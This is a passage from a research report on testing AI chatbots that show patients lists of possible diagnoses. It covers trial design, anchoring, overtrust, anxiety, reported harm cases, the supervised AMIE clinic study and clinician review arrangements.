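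The study's exclusion rules could make the LLM look better than it is. The researchers excluded people who finished in under six minutes with DeepSeek, but only those who finished in under three with the search engine. Someone who gave up after five minutes would therefore be excluded if they were using the chatbot but not if they were using the search engine. The researchers also excluded answers such as "don't know", although a safety test should count failures to reach a conclusion.

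The Oxford percentages are too old to apply to current chatbots. Newer models have more medical knowledge and their questions to users may be better, which should raise m, but there is no good evidence yet on whether users have become better at choosing from the list.

### A protocol for a layperson test

The Oxford Internet Institute compares real-user testing of AI systems to the clinical trials required for new medicines. A test with laypeople needs the same safeguards: random assignment, a control group, and outcome measures chosen in advance.

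1. Recruit people who resemble the product's expected users in age, education, language and experience with chatbots, and leave out those with medical training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 43% to 53% in correct urgency decisions, a trial needs about 390 independent responses per group. Detecting a fall in under-triage from 10% to 5% takes about 430 responses to emergency scenarios in each group.

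2. Use many scenarios, because 600 answers about ten cases reveal little about the eleventh. Include emergencies, harmless complaints and cases in between. Let participants study the scenario and then hide it, so that they describe the symptoms in their own words instead of pasting the text. Give them a sheet with answers to likely follow-up questions, including symptoms the patient does not have. Otherwise, a system that asks good questions will gain nothing from them.

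3. Assign participants at random to the product as released or to a control group. "Whatever you normally use" is the most realistic control, but in 2026 it will often mean another chatbot or an AI summary above the search results. Record what people used, and consider a second control group restricted to ordinary web pages. A further group should receive a good list written by clinicians, with no conversation. This measures k directly, since everyone in the group sees the right condition.

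4. Make the chosen level of care the main outcome, and report under-triage and over-triage separately. Then ask which conditions the participant thinks are possible, which of them could be dangerous, and what would make them seek help sooner. These questions are more informative than asking for "all relevant conditions", which most people answer with one.

5. Count everyone assigned to a group, including those who quit, rush or answer "don't know". Apply any exclusion rule equally to all groups.

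6. Save every conversation with the exact version of the product, and have clinicians score the system's list and the participant's conclusion separately. The clinicians should not know which group a conclusion came from.

Satisfaction ratings cannot replace these outcomes. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between three chatbots, but ten laypeople rated them all about equally well. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Ten people are a small sample, but the result fits the Oxford users' difficulty in choosing between suggestions. People's stated intentions are also weak evidence, but the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that research on chatbots for symptom assessment relied largely on them.

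Scoring the list and the conclusion together shows a developer what to fix. If the invented 52-year-old is having a heart attack, the main possibilities are:

| The system's output | The participant's decision | Where to look for the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists heart attack and advises an ambulance | Calls an ambulance | No fault in this case |
| Lists heart attack and advises an ambulance | Takes an antacid | The wording and order of the answer |
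| Omits heart attack; participant never mentioned sweating | Takes an antacid | The system's questions |
| Omits heart attack; participant did mention sweating | Takes an antacid | The system's reasoning |
| Omits heart attack | Calls an ambulance anyway | The system, although the participant came to no harm |

A test that scored only decisions would count the last row as a success, and one that scored only lists would count the second row as a success.

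If participants also answer before they use the system, the tester can calculate two measures that Chanda and colleagues used with physicians:

adoption of correct advice = people who changed from wrong to right / people who were wrong at first and received correct advice

resistance to wrong advice = people who stayed right / people who were right at first and received wrong advice

The physicians in that study adopted correct advice in 64.3% of such cases. Both measures are necessary because people who believe everything the system tells them score 100% on adopting correct advice and zero on rejecting wrong advice. Giving an answer before seeing the system's advice may make participants hold on to that answer, so only a randomly chosen half should answer first. If the two halves reach different final decisions, the tester should take the main result from the half that did not answer first.

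Even a well-run trial with written scenarios leaves out pain, fear and the cost of a real ambulance. Bean and colleagues recommend moving to more realistic conditions once a system succeeds with scenarios. For a patient-facing differential, this means testing with people who have real symptoms, while a clinician follows each conversation and can step in if the person decides to wait when they should not.

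## Measuring what a list of diagnoses does to the patient who reads it

Two people who read the same list and choose the same level of care can still differ in what they believe about their illness, how afraid they are and what they tell the doctor. Researchers have studied these effects mostly with search engines, older symptom checkers and scripted advice, and rarely with chatbots. Their results are therefore a better guide to what a tester should measure than to how large the effects will be.

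### Anchoring on the first diagnosis

Anchoring means holding to an early suggestion and giving later evidence too little weight. *Biased processing of ambiguous symptoms* (Bocklisch, Scholz and colleagues, 2015) reports five experiments on how this happens, using an invented medical scenario. When a symptom fitted several diagnoses, participants tended to read it as support for the one they already thought most likely. A patient who sees "reflux" at the top of a list may likewise attribute sweating to a heavy dinner. But the experiments varied the order of symptoms rather than the order of diagnoses.

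No published experiment appears to have reordered a chatbot's list of diagnoses and measured what laypeople concluded. The closest is a study of search results, *The Presentation of Health-Related Search Results* (Lauckner and Hsieh, 2013), in which 274 students imagined looking up four symptoms, including chest pain, on an imitation Google page. The researchers varied how many of the ten results mentioned a serious illness (heart attack, for chest pain) and whether those results came at the top or bottom. The linked pages had the same content in every version, and every page on brain tumours called them rare. The arrangement still affected how severe the students judged a symptom to be and how likely they thought they were to have the serious illness. Students who gave higher ratings on either measure also tended to feel more frightened and overwhelmed.

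How diagnoses are grouped may matter as well as their position. The Association for Psychological Science's *Checking Off Symptoms Online Affects Our Perceptions of Risk* describes an experiment in which students ticked off six symptoms of a fictional thyroid cancer. Students rated their risk about the same whether the three general symptoms came before or after the three specific ones, but significantly lower when the two kinds alternated. A list that puts all the dangerous diagnoses together might therefore alarm people more than one that mixes them with harmless ones, wherever the group appears.

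Patients also anchor on their own guesses. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021), 5,000 US adults each read one short case and gave a diagnosis before and after a web search, and 85.1% kept their original diagnosis. An AI system that openly disagrees seems to have more influence. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 laypeople chose one of three diagnoses for each of eight cases, then heard a recorded AI recommendation. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials where the recommendation contradicted them and in 1.2% of those where it agreed. But the AI disagreed in exactly half the trials by design, so the overall rate of change was about 23%, not far above the 14.9% in the web study.

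Röthlingshöfer and colleagues call their result confirmation bias. The gap between 45.7% and 1.2% is weak evidence of bias, since people have no reason to change an answer that an adviser has just endorsed. The increase in confidence after agreement is more worrying. The recommendations were scripted and no option counted as medically correct, so the added confidence was unrelated to accuracy. If the invented 52-year-old already suspects reflux and then sees it ranked first, they may stop considering other diagnoses.

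But an incomplete list does not always narrow people's thinking. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* reports a randomised experiment in which some participants received a checklist of possible diagnoses before writing their own. They listed the correct diagnosis 89% of the time when the checklist included it and 66% of the time when it did not. When participants were only prompted to think of alternatives, they listed it 69% of the time, so the incomplete checklist did little measurable harm. Laypeople may do worse, because they can't add a diagnosis they have never heard of, such as a torn aorta.

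### How the patient's anchor can reach the doctor

Suppose the 52-year-old reads the list and tells a doctor, "My reflux is bad tonight." The patient describes the burning and the dinner, because those fit reflux, and leaves out the sweating. The doctor starts from the same diagnosis, with less evidence against it than the patient had, and may never learn that a chatbot suggested it.

Patients seem not to tell clinicians what they have read online. In *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching*, Martin, Quaye and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 300 emergency department patients with new, low-urgency symptoms either to search Google in the waiting room (199 patients) or not to (101). Only 13 of the 300 mentioned online findings to the clinician, so at least 186 of the 199 searchers did not. The clinicians generally rated their liking for such findings low (a median of 16.5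 on a scale from 0 to 100), but they thought the information from those 13 patients had improved shared decisions. When a patient mentions a diagnosis from an app, the doctor can also ask what information the patient gave it.

No study appears to have tested the whole path from list to patient to doctor. A tester could do it in two steps:

1. Laypeople study the chest-pain case, see a list headed by reflux, a list headed by heart attack or no list, and then record themselves describing the symptoms to a doctor.
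2. Doctors who don't know which list the speaker saw listen to one recording each and write a differential diagnosis.

The first step shows whether people leave out the sweating when they describe their symptoms, and the second shows whether this changes the doctor's list. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* is a model for the second step. In one of its experiments, family doctors in England worked on a case of chest pain or constipation with a list of suggested diagnoses that omitted the most likely one. In the new test, the doctor would encounter the suggestion only through what the patient says.

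### Trust in answers that are wrong

Models often state wrong diagnoses with high confidence, so it matters whether readers can recognize the errors. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions from the HealthTap website, had GPT-3 answer them, and asked four physicians whether each answer was accurate. They then showed laypeople a mix of accurate AI answers, less accurate ones, and doctors' replies from the site. In the main experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing the source.

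| Source of the answer | Rated valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The less accurate answers did about as well as the doctors', and willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly among the three. The important comparison for a safety test is between the first two rows, where trust was only 0.2 points lower when accuracy was low.

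The "low accuracy" group wasn't limited to wrong answers, though. It included answers that one physician marked accurate and the other three marked "maybe", so people might be better at spotting plain errors than the table suggests. The doctors' replies were also hurried forum posts that participants found harder to understand, which may have made participants trust them less. Newer models make fewer errors than GPT-3, but they write at least as fluently, so there is little reason to expect that readers now find the remaining errors more easily.

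Shekar and colleagues also told some participants that the answers came from a doctor. This raised trust in the accurate AI answers but not in the less accurate ones, which suggests that readers notice some difference in quality. None of the participants was ill or read a ranked list, so a tester should repeat the experiment with correct and faulty lists for the same patient.

### Worry

Cyberchondria refers to the harmful effects, especially anxiety, of looking up health information online. Much of the evidence is correlational. *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum* (Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of the correlation in seven studies. Correlations can't show whether searching makes people anxious or anxious people search more. *Use of Web-Based Health Services* (Eichenberg and Schott, 2019) provides some support for the second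 explanation. In its survey of 471 people, those with symptoms of hypochondria used the internet more often for health.

Experiments can separate the two explanations, but their results conflict. In *Do Dr. Google and Health Apps Have (Comparable) Side Effects?*, 147 participants, nearly all students, hyperventilated to bring on real bodily symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to google the causes, use a diagnostic app or wait. Google and the app increased health anxiety and made participants feel more need to see a doctor, by similar amounts. Levine and Mehrotra found no change in anxiety after a web search (3.3 out of 5 before and after), and Martin and colleagues found no increase among their emergency patients.

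The settings probably explain much of the disagreement. Levine and Mehrotra's participants imagined that a relative was ill. Martin and colleagues compared anxiety before and after a visit with a clinician, who could have calmed any fear the search had caused. The students had symptoms of their own and no doctor, which is closer to the situation of someone using a chatbot late at night. However, the effects of hyperventilation fade by themselves, so the waiting group may have felt better sooner because nothing kept their attention on the symptoms.

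Chatbots could be better or worse than either tool, because they can explain why a frightening condition is unlikely, but an anxious user can also keep asking about it for hours. Direct evidence is scarce. *Cyberchondria and Health Anxiety in Patients Visiting Hematology Outpatient Clinic* reports finding no study of whether AI use affects health anxiety in people with blood diseases.

Some worry is useful, since a person having a heart attack should be worried enough to call an ambulance. Testers should therefore ask readers how likely they think each dangerous condition is and compare their answers with the probabilities on the list. They should also measure anxiety again a few days later, because anxiety that keeps someone checking their pulse for a month is more harmful than anxiety that passes in an evening.

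### False reassurance and decisions about care

Symptom checkers seem to calm people more often than they alarm them. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* summarises two studies that asked users about their plans before and after they saw the result:

| Tool | Planned less urgent care afterwards | Planned more urgent care afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
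| Buoy, 158,000 consultations | 32% | 4% |
| Ada, patients at a UK family practice | 12.8% | 1.2% |

Neither study established whether the advice was right. Much of the reassurance was probably justified, and it may have spared many people a needless visit. But 32% of Buoy's consultations is about 50,000, and if 1% of those users needed the more urgent care, that would be 500 people. To find them, researchers would have to learn what illness each user turned out to have, which they seldom do. *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions*, a review of research on people who look up symptoms, found that most of the studies (20) never checked whether participants received a diagnosis.

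*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger et al., 2024) describes a patient who delayed seeking care after ChatGPT reassured him. The 63-year-old man had episodes of double vision in the days after a heart procedure. His specialist called them harmless but told him to contact a family doctor or go to an emergency department if they returned. When they did, he suspected a stroke but hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip, so he asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. It answered that it was, that he should inform his doctor, and that such problems usually pass. He stayed at home for about 24 hours until a third episode, then called an ambulance. Doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood supply to the brain that can precede a stroke. He went home two days later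 with no lasting damage.

The man had asked the chatbot only whether a harmless explanation was possible, and it answered that narrow question accurately. When Saenger and colleagues asked the same chatbot whether the symptoms could be a stroke, it told them not to delay seeking care. "Caused by ChatGPT" is too strong a description of the delay, because a specialist had also reassured the man and he wanted good news. But the case suggests also testing each emergency with a question worded the way someone hoping to stay at home would ask it.

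### The Seattle leukaemia case

The best-known death linked to an AI diagnosis is that of Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle who died in December 2025, aged 75. Scientific American reports that he refused treatment for a treatable leukaemia because AI-generated evidence wrongly suggested a rare complication. *He warned about the dangers of AI* (The Star, 2026, originally from the New York Times) gives a fuller account. In August 2024, Riley's oncologist told him it was time to start treatment. Riley became convinced that his cancer had changed into an aggressive form (Richter's transformation) and that the drugs would make it worse. The oncologist saw no sign of this in his blood tests or scans.

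Riley had a report from Perplexity, an AI search engine, that seemed to support him, and he often read the papers such tools cited. His son Ben sent the report to two researchers whose work it cited. One of them, David Bond, thought its sources were only loosely related to the question and that some percentages were made up. Both urged Riley to follow his oncologist's advice. He agreed about a year after the first recommendation, but by then he was too frail for more than a few infusions.

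Ben Riley believes AI probably hastened his father's decline, but he writes in *The role of AI in the death of my father*, "I don't think AI killed my father." His father had distrusted medicine for decades and might well have found other research to justify refusing treatment. Perplexity told the newspaper it was committed to improving accuracy.

A single case like this can show that a failure is possible, even for a scientifically trained user who checks sources, and how it might happen, but not what the patient would have done without the software or how often other users come to harm. Collecting more cases doesn't establish how often harm occurs, because people report failures to registries such as the AI Incident Database, which records Riley's case as *Incident 1426*, but don't report conversations that ended well or had no effect.

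Other reported cases are also limited as evidence. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) covers the lawsuit over a lung clot, whose claims remain allegations. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a chatbot suggested the anti-parasitic drug ivermectin to a man with testicular cancer, but this was an error about treatment, not diagnosis. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review by Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (October 2026), found a significant lack of evidence linking AI-generated misinformation to lasting changes in behaviour or to clinical harm. This finding offers little reassurance, because few studies have followed users for long enough to look for these effects.

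### Benefits of seeing the list

A tester who measures only harm will always conclude that patients should see less. The best evidence of benefit comes from web search. In Levine and Mehrotra's study, 9.6% of people changed from a wrong diagnosis to a right one after searching and 5.4% changed from right to wrong, a small net gain. Their judgement of urgency did not improve.

Evidence that a list leads to earlier care or uncovers a rare condition is mostly anecdotal. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT helped Ben and Ashley Thompson advocate for their son Jack* (2026) describes a Tennessee family who, with ChatGPT's help, recognised that their son's symptoms needed urgent imaging. Doctors then found a tumour on his optic nerves. The limits of the Seattle case apply here too, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to choose this story. Still, a tool used by millions will occasionally suggest a rare disease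 that a doctor has missed, and a trial of common complaints would be too small to detect such cases.

Some people argue that patients have a right to see this information. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act gives patients immediate online access to their test results and clinical notes. Dave deBronkart, a patient activist, told Scientific American that the remedy for misunderstanding is to teach people to use AI better, rather than to keep them ignorant. The argument is strong for a differential diagnosis, since a person deciding whether to pay for an ambulance has a good claim to know that the reason is a possible heart attack. But a chatbot's list is an estimate that may be wrong, unlike a medical record of what a doctor observed, and even if patients have a right to all of it, designers still have to decide what to show first. A product could lead with the next step and show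 the full list to anyone who asks.

In the same article, Laura Adams of the National Academy of Medicine makes the more practical case that a chatbot is "better than nothing" for people who can't get an appointment. That is true if the alternative is nothing, but people in the Oxford trial who used their usual sources, mostly web search, were better at naming relevant conditions than those who used a chatbot.

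### Four ways to present the same result

| Presentation | What the 52-year-old would see | Possible advantage | Possible danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranked by likelihood | Reflux 55%, down to lung clot 5% | Shows every candidate and the uncertainty | Reflux becomes the anchor |
| Grouped by urgency | "Rule out tonight: heart attack, lung clot", then the other three | The dangerous conditions come first | Frightens people whose symptoms are harmless |
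| Questions for a doctor | "Could this be my heart? Do I need an electrocardiogram?" | A better-prepared patient | Implies there is time to wait for an appointment |
| Next step only | "Call an ambulance now" | Hard to misread | Gives no reason, and hides whether the system ever considered the heart |

All four have precedents or supporters. Ada estimates likelihoods, HealthTap's Dr. A.I. ordered causes by seriousness, AMIE gave patients points to raise with their doctor, and Kopka and his co-authors argue for urgency advice without diagnoses. No published trial appears to have compared them, so the last two columns are hypotheses.

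It is also unclear whether a list should give the likelihood of each diagnosis in numbers or words. "Unlikely" might mean 1% to one reader and 30% to another. A figure of 8% is more exact but looks small beside 55%. No experiment seems to have compared the two formats by showing laypeople a list of diagnoses.

### A trial with the chest-pain patient

The protocol for *Impact of alternative diagnostic labels for melanoma in situ* is a useful template. It randomly assigns Australian adults to one of three names for the same very early skin cancer, then asks which treatment they would choose and how anxious they feel. The medical facts stay the same, so any difference comes from the name. A trial of the four presentations could work in the same way:

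1. Recruit adults without medical training and record their general health anxiety at the start.
2. Show them the 52-year-old's conversation with the system and ask them to imagine that the symptoms are their own.
3. Randomly assign each person to one presentation. All four begin with the same sentence, "Call an ambulance now", so the next-step group shows what that advice achieves alone and the other three show what the diagnoses add or take away.
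4. Give a separate set of participants a harmless case, such as a 25-year-old whose chest has been sore to the touch since moving furniture, with matching advice to rest at home. Without this case, the most frightening presentation would win.

The main outcomes are the share of participants who choose to wait in the 52-year-old's case and the share who choose urgent care in the 25-year-old's. Participants should also rate their anxiety immediately and three days later, estimate the chance of a heart attack, and write down what they would tell a doctor.

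The number of people needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who wait in the two groups being compared. The value of z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm, and z₂ sets the chance of detecting a real difference. Before searching the web, 13% of Levine and Mehrotra's participants with an emergency case chose neither emergency nor same-day care. Suppose the ambulance advice alone reduces this to 8%, and the tester wants to know whether adding a ranked list raises it back to 13%. The tester compares three presentations with the next-step group, so an overall false-alarm risk of 5% requires a z₁ of 2.394, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires a z₂ of 0.842.

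n = 10.47 × (0.0736 + 0.1131) / 0.05² ≈ 782

The 52-year-old's case requires four groups of 782, or 3,128 people, and the same number for the 25-year-old's case brings the total to 6,256. Levine and Mehrotra's figures suggest that about 31% of people would choose urgent care for the harmless case. With groups of this size, the study could detect a rise to 39%.

A small pilot should come first, because 13% is probably too low an estimate of the failure rate in the next-step group. Levine and Mehrotra counted same-day care as correct, but a person with a possible heart attack should seek care immediately. If 40% of the next-step group failed to do so, detecting a rise to 45% would take about 2,040 people per group.

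The trial also needs a second part in which the output is wrong, since that is when overtrust and false reassurance mainly do harm. In this part, the system omits heart attack and lung clot and recommends an antacid, and the outcome is the share of people who seek emergency care anyway. A presentation that does well when the system is right may do badly here. For example, a list of reflux, muscle strain and anxiety might prompt someone to ask why it doesn't mention the heart, while "Take an antacid" alone gives the reader nothing to question.

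## Setting up clinician review before the patient sees the list

In clinician review, a qualified clinician checks the AI system's list and can change or withhold it. This check is needed when advice such as "Take an antacid" gives the patient nothing to question. The review may take place before or after the handoff, when the list leaves the system and reaches the patient. The timing largely determines which errors the review can stop.

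### When the clinician acts

| Arrangement | Delay for the patient | Clinician's time | Errors it can stop | Errors it cannot stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before handoff | Minutes to hours, depending on the queue | A few minutes per list | Missing diagnoses, wrong urgency advice and bad wording | Errors from questions the system never asked, unless the clinician contacts the patient |
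| Live supervision | None during the chat, but both people must be free at the same time | The whole conversation | Missed questions and bad advice, as they appear | Whatever the patient does or worries about later |
| A check soon after | None for the list, minutes for a correction | A few minutes per reply | Errors the patient has not yet acted on | Errors the patient acts on immediately, and corrections the patient never opens |
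| A later appointment | None for the list, days for a correction | Little, if the visit was going to happen anyway | Wrong diagnoses of illnesses that can wait | Emergencies before the visit, and patients who never come |

Suppose the system blames reflux for the 52-year-old's chest tightness and omits heart attack, although the patient mentioned sweating. A clinician who has to approve the list will probably notice the sweating and add heart attack. But if the list waits two hours for approval, the patient goes without advice for that time and may be having a heart attack. If the clinician instead checks the list ten minutes after the patient reads it, the patient may already have taken an antacid and gone to bed, and an appointment five days later would be too late.

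A product should therefore wait for a clinician's approval before showing reassurance, but show emergency advice immediately. At worst, sending "Call an ambulance now" without review leads to an unnecessary ambulance trip, and a clinician can still contact the patient while the ambulance is on its way.

Some chatbot services already have clinicians check replies. According to Brodeur and colleagues, a physician has to rate every reply from Mo, health company Alan's chatbot, within 15 minutes. The team behind Therabot, a mental health chatbot, monitors all its responses and contacts users when one is inappropriate. Hippocratic AI's agents hand patients over to nurses, but the agents perform only low-risk tasks that do not involve diagnosis, so their record provides little evidence about lists of possible diseases.

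The costs differ by more than the table suggests. At an illustrative clinician rate of $150 an hour, watching a 20-minute chat costs $50 and checking a list for three minutes costs $7.50. The LLM itself cost $0.04 per patient in a Kenyan trial described below.

### The AMIE clinic study

The study of Google's AMIE by Brodeur and colleagues is the most detailed account of a supervised system that showed real patients its list. It ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and it combined three of the four arrangements:

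1. Up to five days before an urgent care appointment, the patient had a text chat with AMIE on a computer at home. A physician watched the entire chat through screen-sharing, with their own camera and microphone off.
2. AMIE asked about the symptoms, summarised what it had gathered and invited corrections. It then presented possible diagnoses as topics for the coming visit.
3. As soon as the chat ended, the supervising physician talked to the patient, answered concerns and corrected any errors.
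4. A different clinician saw the patient at the appointment. The research team sent this clinician the transcript, a summary and the list beforehand.

The supervisors had to stop a chat for any of four reasons: immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, significant distress caused by the chat, potential for clinical harm, or the patient's own request. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished, and 98 of those attended their appointments. Technical problems and protocol deviations accounted for most of the losses.

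The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats. With that many chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. A chat can also need a doctor's help without meeting any of the criteria for stopping it. The March 2026 version of the study describes three occasions when a supervisor made a remark to the patient. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

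The Lancet published the study in October, according to Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The journal version has a higher count of remarks. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports one conversation with an invented statement and five in which supervisors added clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at up to six chats. Six in 100 would mean a true rate between 2% and 13%, so the need for a physician's input was uncommon but not negligible. It is unclear whether any of these remarks prevented harm.

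Most of the remarks added something the chat had left out. If the review screen had offered only "approve" and "reject", the supervisor could not have asked the question that ruled out an emergency.

Hits Radio reports that one patient became anxious after AMIE listed a possible cancer, and that a doctor later rated the conversation "somewhat harmful". Distress was one of the reasons a supervisor could stop a chat, so the supervisor either did not notice the patient's anxiety or did not consider it serious enough. Reviewers who look only for wrong diagnoses can miss this kind of harm, because cancer may have been reasonable to list.

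### What patients and doctors thought of it

The patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat and stayed higher after the appointment. This is evidence of acceptance, and it could even be a warning sign if patients come to trust the system more than its accuracy justifies. But fewer than half the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy.

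Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits. In 57% of these visits, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, they compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and said visits had shifted from collecting information to verifying it. This saves time if the information is right, but a doctor who only verifies a story may never ask about what is missing from it. The supervisors also warned that doctors could anchor on AMIE's diagnoses.

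The physicians judged AMIE's lists about as good as the clinic doctors'. They also compared the doctors' treatment plans with plans that AMIE wrote for the researchers only. They found no significant difference in safety, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value. The clinic doctors had examined the patients and had access to their records, and many had read AMIE's transcript, so the ratings do not compare two independent opinions. The ratings are reasonable evidence that AMIE's lists were fit for a doctor to read, but weaker evidence that AMIE could replace the doctor.

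### How far the clinic results carry

The study had no control group, so it can't establish whether the chatbot made patients better or worse off. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), writing for Google, acknowledge this in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*. Google's parent company paid for the research.

Its patients were also at lower risk than people who type symptoms into a chatbot on their own. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Still, two patients who should have been excluded reached the chat, because the reason they gave when booking was not what they wanted to discuss. A product that relies on the user's opening statement to exclude such cases will miss some of them too.

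Patients knew that a physician was watching. Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with information they had found online, and such challenges are known to affect the safety of LLM answers. Seven physicians shared the supervision, averaging about 14 completed chats each, so the study also does not show how well a reviewer concentrates after several hundred uneventful lists. Halfway through, after 50 chats, the team switched the system from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were slow.

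The researchers conclude that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, made the same point to Hits Radio, noting that every patient also spoke to the supervising doctor afterwards. The result applies to AMIE used with supervisors, so a company that copied the chatbot without them could not cite it as evidence of safety.

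### Giving the list only to the physician

Vedadi and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter design, guardrailed AMIE, with patient actors. AMIE takes the history, then ends the conversation without giving any medical guidance. It sends its list and treatment plan only to an overseeing physician, who decides what to tell the patient. According to Brodeur and colleagues, AMIE gave the overseeing physician better histories, lists and plans than nurse practitioners, physician assistants or primary care doctors did working under the same restrictions.

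This design makes review unavoidable, since the patient has nothing to read until a physician has acted. It also lets one physician handle many conversations, because nobody has to watch them live. But giving the reviewer better material doesn't guarantee a better review, and a persuasive write-up might make an error harder to notice. Tests with actors following a script also don't cover patients who deteriorate while they wait. A real patient who has answered 20 questions about chest pain and then sees "A doctor will contact you" may take the absence of a warning as reassurance. The rule against giving guidance therefore needs an exception for emergencies.

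### Whether reviewers notice a wrong diagnosis

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewing clinician may sign off on a list because it looks plausible, and the review then gives the patient no added protection.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports on three cases, including one in which students did worse after consulting the model. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis who had had symptoms for four months. Of the 34 students in the LLM group, 25 diagnosed her correctly without the model. All 34 then consulted GPT-4o, which ranked juvenile idiopathic arthritis first for 23 of them. Afterwards, only 18 students were correct, and the number who chose juvenile idiopathic arthritis had risen from one to 13.

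The error was easy to check, because juvenile idiopathic arthritis by definition begins before the age of 16. Two students asked the model about the age limit and kept their correct answer. So the students probably had enough knowledge to reject the suggestion, but most of those who switched did not look for the fact that ruled it out. (The paper counts only eight cases of over-reliance across all three vignettes, which is hard to reconcile with 12 additional students choosing the juvenile disease in this one.)

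Qualified doctors also abandon right answers for an AI system's wrong ones. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment, physicians did this with 17 of 48 right answers. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that human oversight also fails to catch specific AI errors in ordinary hospital paperwork before it reaches patients.

Hiding the list from reviewers would avoid the bias but lose a large benefit. In another of the student cases, nobody in the control group found the right diagnosis, while 85.3% of those with the LLM did. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* found that clinicians who used AMIE on difficult journal cases listed more of the appropriate diagnoses, apparently without taking longer than those who used ordinary searches. Reviewers need the list because it can suggest diagnoses they have not considered,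 but they also need some protection against its mistakes.

Asking reviewers how sure they are is a poor way to catch errors. Before the students used the LLM, those who were more confident were more often right. Afterwards, the students' confidence had risen from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10 and was no longer clearly related to accuracy. A rule that sent a second clinician only the cases reviewers were unsure about could therefore miss many of the errors.

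### A trial in which the AI system checked the clinician

In the largest randomised trial of an LLM in primary care, the LLM reviewed clinicians' work instead of clinicians reviewing its output. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an LLM. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and deliver much of Kenya's primary care. For those working with the LLM, GPT-4o checked their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which they could ignore.

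The analysis included 9,347 encounters. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and death.

| | With the LLM | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encounters | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the LLM, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician the odds of failure were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The two figures can differ in direction because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the LLM group and 401 to the comparison group, while another contributed 90 and 585. Neither figure establishes an effect, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving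 of treatment failure, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

Clinicians wrote better notes with the LLM, and experts were more likely to rate their diagnoses as appropriate (odds ratio 1.74), but patient outcomes did not change. Most people in primary care recover whatever happens, so a pilot study will almost never show that review prevents deaths. Simulations for this trial suggested that detecting modest differences in rare clinical events would take more than 100,000 patients.

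In the same trial, a panel of doctors examined 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel judged 716 of these decisions unjustified. At least 634 of the unjustified decisions involved advice the panel considered sound, because only 82 alerts fell outside the 918.

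These clinicians seem to have relied on the LLM too little, while the students relied on it too much, possibly because the clinicians had already assessed a patient in person and the students had only a written case outside their experience. A tester has to measure both failures, because training reviewers to be sceptical could reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

### How many errors get through

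Suppose the system produces 1,000 lists, of which 50 contain a serious error. If clinicians fail to read a share u of the lists and catch a share c of the errors in those they do read, then:

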